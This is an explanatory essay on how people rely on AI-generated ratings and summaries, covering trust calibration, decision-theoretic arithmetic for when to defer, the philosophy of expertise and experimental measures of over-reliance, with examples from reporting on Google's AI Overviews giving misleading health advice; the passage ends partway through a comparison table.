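# Reliance on AI-generated ratings and summaries, and how well it tracks competence across domains

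## What does it mean to rely well on an AI rating or summary?

Relying on an AI-generated rating or summary means acting on it without checking it yourself. Search engines show AI-written summaries above their links, judges consult software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and teachers mark essays with large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text). Engineers and psychologists had already spent decades studying the same behaviour in pilots and plant operators, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

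Suppose a woman who writes in her second language has spent months using a search engine's AI summaries to check her grammar. She could usually confirm the answers because the corrected sentences read better. One evening she asks whether a new painkiller is safe with the blood thinner she takes. She gets a yes, in the same even prose, and swallows the tablet. The answer may well be right, but she trusts the tool because of her experience with grammar, where she could catch its mistakes, and she has no similar way to check what it tells her about drugs.

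### What a score, a rating and a summary leave out

A score reduces a case to a number. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of COMPAS, a program that classifies criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. Two defendants with quite different histories can get the same score, and a judge who sees only the number cannot tell which facts produced it. But a score of this kind predicts an event, so researchers can later compare the prediction with the ground truth (the correct answer or actual outcome), which here is whether the defendant reoffended.

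When a language model gives an essay four out of five, the rating depends on both the essay and a standard for what makes an essay good. A teacher can agree with every observation about the essay and still reject the rating, because she values an original argument more than tidy paragraphs. No later event will show whether the rating was right, so it is usually checked against another rater's opinion.

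Readers can look up each claim in a summary, but they can't tell from the summary alone what it leaves out. In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *Google's AI search puts users at risk with its health advice*, from the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, reports that some Overviews listed "normal" values for liver tests without regard to age, sex, ethnicity or country. The British Liver Trust, a charity, warned that such lists could falsely reassure people with serious liver disease, who often have no symptoms early on. Google disputed the investigation. Search Engine Journal, in *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, quotes its reply that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the "vast majority" of Overviews are factual and helpful. That reply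 does not fully address the liver example, because a list can mislead the person reading it even if every number in it is correct for somebody.

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a pre-2025 study that measured a chatbot's inaccuracies and omissions separately. Researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about the 50 most frequently used prescription and over-the-counter medicines and compared its answers with a patient-information website. Mean accuracy was 88.7% and mean completeness 76.7%. Experts who examined a subset of 20 questions found about half of the answers in line with the scientific consensus. The models have since changed, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between inaccuracy and omission still holds. A patient can check a statement by looking it up, but to discover an omission she needs the fuller text that the summary was supposed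 to save her from reading. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) makes a related complaint about health searches, that people who used to compare several sources now get one synthetic answer without the reasoning behind it.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or will perform as needed, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the source's output, fully or in part. Lee and See (2004) made this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on people and machines, because earlier writers had used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances determine whether the intention becomes an act. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch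 it on.

The link can fail in the other direction too. A judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience may, as Eckhardt and colleagues point out, still base a sentence on it, for want of an alternative or to shift the responsibility. A survey in which people report that they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence about what they do with its answers. (Many philosophers hold that nobody can trust an inanimate object at all, only rely on it. The thinner sense of trust as expectation avoids that dispute.)

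An AI output can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four combinations. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, names them roughly as follows.

| | Person follows the output | Person does not follow the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

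The woman with the painkiller is in the left-hand column and has no idea which row she is in.

The table is a clear record of what happened, but it can be an unfair judgement of the person. Passi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Fok and Weld (2023). Suppose that a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong. In the table this counts as over-reliance, although no sensible adviser would have told the person to do anything else. Fok and Weld call this kind of assessment "outcome-graded". Their alternative, "strategy-graded" assessment, depends on whether the person had good reason to expect the system to do better than they would alone.

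In general, it is better to define good reliance by a person's strategy for using a source than by how individual decisions turn out. Over-reliance means following a source more than its accuracy and the available evidence justify, and under-reliance means following it less than they justify. A researcher can't establish either from one bad outcome, and needs a series of cases or a good account of the information the person had.

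Relying well on an AI tool takes both a suitable overall level of reliance and discrimination, the ability to tell the tool's right outputs from its wrong ones case by case. Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, and someone follows it in 80 of the 100. Her reliance is calibrated, in that its level matches the tool's accuracy. But if she picks the 80 cases at random, she will on average follow 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones.

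Summaries also fit the table badly because it assumes that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. Passi and colleagues note that generative systems often break both assumptions. A summary with nine true sentences and one wrong dose belongs in both rows. Researchers also disagree about what "following" means. Some of those Eckhardt and colleagues surveyed count over-reliance only when a person starts with a correct answer and abandons it for the machine's wrong one. On that definition, the woman with the painkiller could not over-rely, since she had no answer to abandon. A study's definition therefore affects how much over-reliance it finds, whichever formula it uses.

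### Misuse and disuse

Older research on automation has names for these failures. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine or can bias their decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing automation. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance.

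Lee and See describe a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Disuse often has an understandable cause. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the danger is. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of hazards but also sounds in 5% of safe checks. Over 100,000 checks, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and for 4,995 safe checks. Only about 2% of the alarms are real, and after a few hundred of them a crew will tend to stop responding promptly. The paper *Dual-Task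 Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls this the cry-wolf effect.

AI summaries in search don't fit this vocabulary well, because "use" was meant to describe a voluntary choice. The summaries appear by default, and BMJ observes that most people who look up a symptom never chose to consult an AI system. Whether this counts as abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense depends on how much thought the company gave to the effect on readers, which outsiders can't easily judge.

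### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a machine's abilities, two of which are calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the machine matches its capability. This differs from calibrated confidence, which is a property of stated probabilities and means, for example, that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a tool's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% across tasks but a user's expectations range only from 70% to 75%, her resolution is poor.

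Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. This idea matters most for AI systems that answer questions on any subject. Functional specificity means trusting each function according to how well it works. Someone with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole machine.

A user's trust can be well calibrated on average even when its functional specificity is low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool is right 96% of the time on grammar and 76% of the time on drug interactions, and that a user asks about each equally often. If she expects the tool's overall accuracy of 86% on every question, a study that pooled her answers would find her trust perfectly calibrated. But she trusts the tool 10 points too little on grammar, so she rechecks sentences that were fine, and 10 points too much on drug interactions.

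People can do better than this under the right conditions. In experiments on simulated process plants that Lee and See review, operators worked with several automatic controllers, and a fault in one lowered trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently. Operators still relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance, and a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. They seem to have needed to know where the machine went wrong. The plant's design made this much easier because each controller was separate and had its own job. Lee and See caution that how specific people's trust is depends on what information they see and what they are trying to do.

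Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. Trust should change when the machine's capability changes, whether because something broke or because the machine handles the current situation badly. Trust usually lags behind such changes, and Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the lag fairly well. The simplest such equation is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is the level of trust the machine's present performance supports, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden fault, trust moves about 63% of the way to its new level in time τ, then covers the rest more and more slowly. A small τ means high temporal specificity. In one set of experiments, a time-series model of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

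### Why a general-purpose model is harder to rely on than an alarm

A cockpit alarm performs a single task, though it may do so badly. When it sounds, the crew checks whether the hazard is there, so over time they get a sense of how often the alarm is right. They need only one level of trust in it, perhaps adjusted for weather or traffic.

People use the same text box to ask a language model about grammar, tax law, drug interactions and the plot of a novel, and its accuracy differs among these subjects. The plant operators had a panel that separated one function from another, but users of a language model have to work out for themselves which subjects it handles well. The tone of its answers gives them little help. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Google's AI search features presented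 right and wrong answers with the same confidence. According to Passi and colleagues, people who lack a better sign often take an answer's fluency, length and speed as evidence that it is accurate. But a model can be fluent on any subject.

The other grounds for trust are also weak. Lee and See sort them into performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Purpose can influence people's judgment. In one experiment, they judged the content on a television set that showed only news to be better than the content on a set that showed everything. But when a tool is built for everything, its purpose doesn't indicate what it does well. Nearly all of its users don't understand its process either, so they are left with performance, and on many subjects they never find out how it performed. If the painkiller harms the woman in the example,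 she may blame the drug or her age. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance does harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it.

People could use published accuracy figures in place of experience, but the computer scientist David Bader complains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that Google has released no comprehensive, independently verified figures for its Overviews. Warnings could also help if people saw them in time. However, the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny that its health disclaimers are missing when the advice first appears, or that they come below the summary in smaller, lighter type.

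Variation over time is a different problem. Popular Science notes in *Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour* that a wrong Overview may come out right when the user repeats the search. Users can't adjust to changes between identical searches the way an operator can adjust after learning that a worn pump fails more often in the cold. At most, temporal specificity here means matching expectations to the tool's average accuracy on that kind of question and revising them whenever the company replaces the model.

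Low self-confidence probably makes it harder to rely well on AI. In the research that Lee and See review, people with little confidence in their own ability relied more on the automatic controller. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. If the same holds for language models, people will lose the least trust after errors on the subjects they know least about.

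The harm from trusting a source equally on everything depends on how much its accuracy varies between domains, the kinds of task or subject in which a source has its own level of accuracy. If the invented tool had been right 96% of the time on grammar and 94% on drug interactions, an expectation of 95% on both would have been off by only one percentage point on each, and the woman would have lost very little by treating them alike. The harm also depends on whether people carry their expectations over from one domain to another, which only experiments can show.

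## When is it rational to follow a score or summary?

Whether to follow an AI output depends on how accurate the system is on that kind of question, how accurate the person would be alone, how often the two make the same mistakes, and how bad a mistake would be. Decision theory combines these with fairly simple arithmetic. The calculations below use invented numbers and assume the accuracies are known. Most readers of an AI summary don't have these figures, and much of the philosophy of expertise is about people in their position.

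### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose an AI system answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and a person does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. The four combinations of right and wrong answers then have these probabilities.

| | Person is right | Person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
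| **AI is right** | 56% | 24% |
| **AI is wrong** | 14% | 6% |

When a person and an AI give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Here they disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, of those. That is well below its overall accuracy of 80%, because disagreement from a reasonably good judge is evidence that the AI is wrong. It is still more than half, so a person who knows nothing else about the case should go with the AI. If she always does, she will be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% if she always keeps her own answer and 75% if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. When the two agree, their answer is right in 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, of cases.

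To do better than 80%, she must be able to tell which disagreements she is right about. If she could always do this, she would reach 94%. Her own confidence may help. Suppose she is right on 90% of the questions she feels sure about, while the AI is still right on 80% of them. The AI is then right in only 31% of their disagreements on these questions (0.08/(0.08 + 0.18)), so she should keep her answer.

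Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a general rule that covers both cases. When an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should be the one you would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic might split a modest restaurant bill and reach shares of $28 and $280. The friend who got $28 can still think she is probably right, because she would have said in advance that she probably would be if the other's answer ever struck her as absurd. By the same reasoning, a patient can reject a dose a hundred times larger than the one on the packet, even if it comes from a system that is usually more accurate about medicines than she is.

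The rule doesn't let someone favour an answer simply because it is their own. Elga imagines two people who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, she could add up the disagreements and conclude that she was the better judge, without any evidence of it. A teacher makes this mistake if she counts every gap between her mark and a language model's as the model's error, and the opposite mistake if she counts every gap as her own. To find out who was wrong, she needs a third marker or another outside check.

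In practice, errors are seldom independent, since a misleading question can cause both parties to make a mistake. If the accuracies stay at 80% and 70% but both are wrong on 15% of questions instead of 6%, they disagree on only 20% of questions, and the AI is right in three-quarters of those. Agreement is also less reassuring, because the shared answer is right only about 81% of the time.

### Numerical estimates

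Many AI outputs are numbers on a scale, such as a house price or a mark out of 100, and a person can move part of the way towards them. Call the person's estimate h and the AI's estimate a. Her final estimate is (1 − w)h + wa, where w is the weight she puts on the AI. (This is the "weight of advice" that psychologists measure in experiments.)

Let s_h and s_a be the spreads, or standard deviations, of the two sets of errors, and let r be the correlation between them. If neither party is biased upwards or downwards, the variance of the final error is

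V(w) = (1 − w)²s_h² + w²s_a² + 2w(1 − w)r·s_h·s_a.

To find the weight with the smallest variance, differentiate with respect to w and set the result to zero:

−2(1 − w)s_h² + 2w·s_a² + 2(1 − 2w)r·s_h·s_a = 0.

Collecting the terms in w gives

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a).

Suppose the person's errors have a spread of 10 points, the AI's have a spread of 6, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The best weight on the AI's estimate is (100 − 18)/(136 − 36), or 0.82. The combined estimate then has an error spread of about 5.7, slightly better than the AI's 6. If she weights the two estimates equally, the spread is about 6.6, which is worse than using the AI's estimate alone.

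At a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the AI's figure is exactly 1, so her own estimate adds nothing. This happens whenever the correlation r equals s_a/s_h. If r is higher, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, and she should move past the AI's figure, away from her own, because her estimate mainly indicates the direction of an error they share. Hardly anyone knows r well enough to try this, so a weight of 1 is a sensible limit.

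A person with larger errors can improve on the AI's score more than a person with smaller ones, if the larger errors are less correlated with the AI's. Combined with this AI, someone with an error spread of 10 and no correlation reduces the final spread to about 5.1, while someone with a spread of 8 and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to 5.9. A marker who looks at the AI's score before reading the essay will probably contribute less, because her own mark is likely to move towards that score and share its errors. The formula also doesn't correct a constant bias, so if a model marks every essay five points too high, she has to subtract five points before combining the marks.

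### Base rates

As the cockpit alarm example showed, most alarms are false when the hazard is rare. For the same reason, a tool can deserve more reliance in one place than in another. For example, a program might flag patient records for a disease with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

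In a general clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, 1,000 records include 20 patients with it and 980 without. The program flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the 980, so only 18 of its 116 flags are right, or about 16%. In a specialist clinic where 30% have the disease, it produces 270 correct flags and 70 false ones, so about 79% are right. The program's overall accuracy is 90% in both clinics, and a doctor who knew only that figure could not tell how seriously to take a flag. The unflagged records show the opposite pattern: 99.8% of those patients are free of the disease in the general clinic, against about 95% in the specialist one. A doctor who moves from the first clinic to the second should trust the flags more and the all-clears less. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in both clinics, which somebody would have to test.)

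Whether to rely on a score depends on what one would do as a result. A flag that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on, since it raises the chance of disease from 2% to 16%. If missing a case is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up test, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The same flag would be a poor reason for surgery.

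### When is it worth checking?

A check is worth making when

chance of error × loss from acting on the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check.

The invented tool in the previous section was wrong on 24% of questions about drug interactions and 4% of questions about grammar. Suppose a wrong answer about the painkiller would cost the woman $5,000 on average, counting harm to her health, and a call to a pharmacist costs $5 of her time and catches 90% of errors. The call then saves her an expected 0.24 × $5,000 × 0.9 = $1,080. If a grammar mistake costs her $2 and a reference book would also catch 90% of errors, looking it up saves about 7 cents. She was still right to check the grammar, because rereading a sentence takes almost no time, but she should have called the pharmacist too.

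A user deciding whether to check an answer can easily overlook how likely the check is to catch an error. Asking the same system again, or another system with the same gap in its training data, may produce the same wrong answer. Some checks also introduce errors, as when a hurried colleague overturns a correct answer, so a full calculation of a check's value subtracts the expected loss from those errors.

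A reader who always read the full source to look for omissions would be better off without the summary. She can instead check only the claims her decision depends on, or check a random sample of summaries to decide how far to trust the rest. A check can also improve every later decision about the same tool, a benefit the inequality above leaves out. Checks are therefore worth most when someone has just started using the tool.

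### Choosing a source without being able to judge its answers

All of these calculations need accuracy figures, which a novice usually lacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how such a person could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Some philosophers had held that a layperson's trust in an expert is bound to be blind, and others that people may accept what a speaker tells them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman replied that what a hearer learns about the speaker matters a great deal on either view. For example, if you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed, you may reasonably believe a stranger who describes the passing traffic, but not after you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. A general permission to believe speakers also doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, as two chatbots might about the painkiller.

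He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five apply to AI outputs, though some apply much less well than others.

A novice gets little direct help from experts' arguments, because she can't assess most of the premises. Goldman allows that she may still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows the subject better. He warns against relying on quickness and smoothness, because good debaters and well-coached witnesses can show both without expertise. A bare score comes with no argument. A language model will produce an argument for the score on request, but it will do so quickly and smoothly whether the score is right or wrong.

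*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, contrasts assessing the issue yourself with assessing the people who testify about it. It describes the first approach as extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Someone who reads a model's explanation to decide whether to accept its medical advice is taking the first approach.

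Agreement between sources can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose source X says "yes" to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it turns even odds into 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second source Y, equally good and independent of X once the truth of the claim is fixed, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if Y always repeats X, then once X has said "yes", Y will too, whether or not the claim is true, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman shows that Y's "yes" also adds nothing when Y copies X only some of the time, provided Y is as likely to copy X's mistakes as X's correct answers. He calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

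Asking a model for the same rating several times can average out random variation, but if the model favours long essays, every run will favour them. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Elga accepts that so many independent peers should outweigh one person's own view. Ninety-nine runs of one model provide much weaker evidence than 99 independent judges if the runs share the same bias.

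Benchmark tests and independent audits of AI systems are the counterpart of appraisals by qualified people. They are useful to the extent that they cover the questions the user asks, and a good result in law does not show that a model's answers about drugs are reliable. Who ran the test also matters. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Users have reason to be similarly cautious about accuracy figures from a company that sells an AI system, even if nobody has lied.

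Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can use them even if she doesn't know the right answers now, because she may be able to check them later. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true can thus demonstrate her expertise to people who don't understand her methods.

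A score that predicts reoffending can build a track record in the same way, although a judge might wait years for the outcomes and someone would have to collect them. An essay mark can't build one because there is no later outcome to compare it with. Summaries can be checked against their sources, but someone has to make the comparison. A yes-or-no output needs a longer track record than a detailed prediction because it is much easier to get right by luck.

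### Should anyone defer completely?

Suppose that a person does have good reason to think a source better than she is. She might then adopt its opinion whole. Elga says that you treat a source as an "expert" if your probability for a claim, given that the source has probabilities P′, simply is the source's probability:

P(H | source has P′) = P′(H).

He treats his weather forecaster this way. But if he had been secretly seeding the clouds and she put the chance of rain at 5%, he should not settle on 5%. He should use the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. He calls this treating her as a "guru", and the formula becomes

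P(H | source has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the information he has and she lacks.

The distinction matters for scores because they often omit something the user knows. Suppose a defendant had a paralysing stroke after his arrest, and the risk program has no field for it. The judge can accept how the program weighed the facts it received and still refuse to use its score. She has to estimate for herself what the score would have been with the stroke included. A conversational system is more flexible. The woman with the painkiller can add that she has kidney disease and ask again, provided she realises it is relevant.

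Elga thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised cases. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that something had gone wrong with her. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people should not be certain of their ability to pick good advisers.

The "expert" formula also fails for "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Let H be the claim that P′ is the set of probabilities that deserves deference. If you suppose that H is true, your probability for H is 1. But a modest expert's probability for H is less than 1, so the two sides of the formula cannot be equal. *Deference done better* addresses this problem by proposing instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their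 opinions rather than your own.

This is a demanding standard for an AI score. Suppose a tool's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time, but its 99% predictions come true only 90% of the time. A user might sensibly rely on it when better-than-even odds are enough to act, but not when she needs near certainty. Under this definition, that selective use doesn't count as deference. She can apply the definition by asking which decisions she would let the score settle, and she may find fewer than she expected.

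Deference can also vary by subject. Elga notes that a person might count someone as an equal in arithmetic but not on euthanasia. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, a discussion of his view, observes that people can be experts in many areas and systematically wrong in another. Deference therefore needs the functional specificity described earlier, though this leaves open how far success in one domain should raise expectations in the next. Elga does not say how much to defer to any given adviser, a question he calls huge, difficult and specific to each domain.

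The problem is hardest for ratings on contested subjects. In one of Elga's examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about most of the questions connected with it, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann has no neutral way to rate Beth's judgement about abortion, so she judges Beth by those connected questions, on which she thinks Beth is usually wrong. A user who asks a language model to rank essays on abortion may judge the model in the same way. She will then rate it highly if its other answers match her views, and she will learn very little from its agreement with her about the essays.

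### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a stronger role to deference. She holds that when I have good grounds to regard someone as an authority, the fact that they believe something replaces my own reasons about the matter, rather than being weighed alongside them. She argues that if the authority is more likely than I am to reach the truth, I lower my chance of being right each time I let my own reasons override their judgement.

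Jennifer Lackey rejects Zagzebski's view that people should set their own reasons aside when they follow an authority. She treats experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence, often very strong evidence, to be added to what a person already has. Lackey objects that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to recognise an outrageous claim. A doctor who treated a dosing program as an authority in Zagzebski's sense would have no grounds for refusing a lethal dose. Zagzebski's defenders can answer that such an output is evidence that the program was never an authority on the case. But the doctor needs some of her own medical knowledge to see that, so she cannot have set all of it aside.

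The calculations above suggest that Zagzebski and Lackey are each right about some cases. In the yes-or-no example, a person with no special information about a disagreement does best if she always adopts the AI's answer. With numerical estimates, the best weight for her own view is 0.18 at a correlation of 0.3 and zero at a correlation of 0.6, as Zagzebski would advise in the second case. Lackey's account can accommodate all three results, since adding up the evidence may show that one piece contributes nothing.

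Zagzebski's rule may still be the better one to follow if people weigh evidence badly. In that example, the person who split the difference had an error spread of 6.6, while simply deferring would have given her 6. So the disagreement depends partly on whether people who keep weighing their own reasons come close to the best weight, which is an empirical question. A radiologist could get some of the benefits of both approaches by following a program's reading and recording every case in which she would have decided otherwise. She would lose little accuracy, and the record would help her notice if the program got worse.

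### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

Most of this literature concerns people, who can give reasons. Durán and Formanek (2018) argued that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation even when it is too complex for anyone to follow every step, provided the simulation is a reliable process. This is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their grounds for thinking a simulation reliable are tests of the code and of its fit with the world, results that hold up when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

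On this account, a judge doesn't need to understand how a risk program works if researchers have compared its predictions with what defendants later did. The account gives less support for relying on an essay score, because there is no outcome to test the score against. It also doesn't provide the reasons for a decision about a defendant, and he may have a right to those reasons however accurate the program is.

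A well-known objection to reliabilism applies well to AI summaries. As Elga describes it, simple reliabilism implies that if your colour vision is in fact reliable, you can know that a wall is red just by looking at it. You would then also know that your vision worked on that occasion. After looking at many walls, you could conclude that your vision is reliable, although you have only compared its results with themselves. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping" and generally regard it as illegitimate.

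Someone who has accepted a hundred AI answers about medicines without checking any can easily conclude that the tool has a perfect record, because she remembers a hundred useful answers and no mistakes. She would remember the same thing if a quarter of the answers had been wrong and she had never found out. Durán and Formanek avoid the crudest form of this problem by looking for outside evidence of reliability. But the developers may have that evidence when the user doesn't, which leaves her with the novice's problem of deciding whom to believe.

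Critics of reliabilism also ask which process must be reliable, a difficulty known as the generality problem. The invented tool was right 86% of the time overall and 76% of the time on drug interactions, and its accuracy on blood thinners could be lower or higher. All three figures describe the process that produced the answer about the painkiller. A simulation of airflow over a wing has a fairly narrow class of relevant uses, which engineers can test. A general-purpose model's uses can be classified in countless ways, and a user who picks the broadest class will be overconfident on the subjects where the model is weakest. The best choice is probably the narrowest class for which somebody has enough test results to give a meaningful figure.

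### What sensitivity to reliability requires

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its AI model, Claude, compares dependence on AI with dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people rely on without being able to verify what they learn. It says that such dependence can be healthy, but only if the source is reliable enough and people's trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". Helping to bring about these conditions is an aim for Claude's behaviour, not evidence that users' trust is in fact sensitive to reliability. The wording dates from January 2026, and Anthropic describes the constitution as a living document.

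The second condition goes beyond simple reliabilism, which requires only that the source be reliable. A natural way to understand it is to imagine a worse source. If the woman's tool had been right about drug interactions only half the time, her experience with it on grammar would have been the same, its prose would have read just as smoothly, and she would still have taken the tablet. Her trust did not depend on how reliable the tool was about drugs, even if the answer she got was correct.

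People who never check anything themselves can still meet the condition if others check for them. If an encyclopedia became unreliable, reviewers, rival publishers and specialists would probably complain. Patients who can't judge a pharmacist's advice benefit from licensing exams and from a professional body that can strike pharmacists off. If either source became much worse, there is a fair chance that the people who use it would hear about it and trust it less.

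For this to work with AI, someone independent has to test the system on the relevant kind of question and repeat the test when the company changes the model. The results then have to reach users in a form they can act on. A single accuracy figure for all subjects would not help the woman. She also has to read the results and be willing to change her habits if they are bad. If every user leaves the testing to others, it may not get done.

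Where no such figures exist, a user has to test some answers herself or use a source whose reliability others monitor. A small random sample is usually enough to reveal a bad tool. If a tool gets 24% of drug questions wrong and she can spot every error, she has a 94% chance of finding at least one in ten checks. Showing that a tool is good takes many more checks. After 100 correct answers out of 100, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%, and only for that kind of question and that version of the model. If one wrong answer could kill her, 3% is much too high, and she should ask the pharmacist every time.

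## How do researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance?

Most measures of reliance come from one kind of experiment, in which a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's answer, and then answers again. Psychologists first used this design to study advice between people. Researchers later replaced the human adviser with an AI system, and such studies surged around 2020 (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*). The participant's first answer shows what she would have said without advice, so researchers can attribute most changes in the second answer to the AI.

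Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Four showed the question and the advice together, and some of these used both designs. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the simpler design of showing both together because many people who use AI at work never make a separate decision first. They also warn that people may cling to their first answer.

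### How far people move towards advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a teacher gives an essay 60, a language model gives it 70, and she settles on 68, she has moved 8 of the 10 marks toward the model's rating, so her weight of advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its mark. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, and erratic when they are close. If they differ by one mark, moving one mark toward the advice counts as complete adoption. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway or one in which half adopt the advice and half ignore it.

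The weight of advice measures how much the model influenced the teacher. To judge whether that influence was too strong, a researcher also needs to know the errors of both the teacher and the model. In the previous section's example, where the errors had spreads of 10 and 6 and a correlation of 0.3, the best weight was 0.82. The teacher's weight of 0.8 would be almost ideal in that case, but far too high if the model's marks were mostly noise.

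For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers often report an agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. A switch rate avoids this problem by counting how often people change their first answer to the AI's. Neither measure distinguishes correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

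Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023. "Relative AI reliance" is how often a person accepts the AI's answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often she keeps her own answer when she starts out right and the AI is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found the first measure in 10 of the 22 studies they examined and the second in 9.

### One set of answers, several scores

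The yes-or-no example from the previous section shows how these measures differ. Out of 100 questions, the AI and the participant are both right on 56, only the AI is right on 24, only the participant is right on 14, and neither is right on 6. Suppose she accepts the AI's answer on 20 of the 24 questions where only the AI is right, and keeps her own on 5 of the 14 where only she is right. When the two agree, she keeps the shared answer. The table compares her with someone who ignores the AI, someone who always follows it, and someone who can tell which answer is right whenever the two disagree.

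| | Ignores the AI | Accepts 20 of 24, resists 5 of 14 | Always follows | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement rate** | 62% | 91% | 100% | 86% |
| **Switch rate (share of 38 disagreements)** | 0% | 76% | 100% | 63% |
| **Useful corrections accepted** | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
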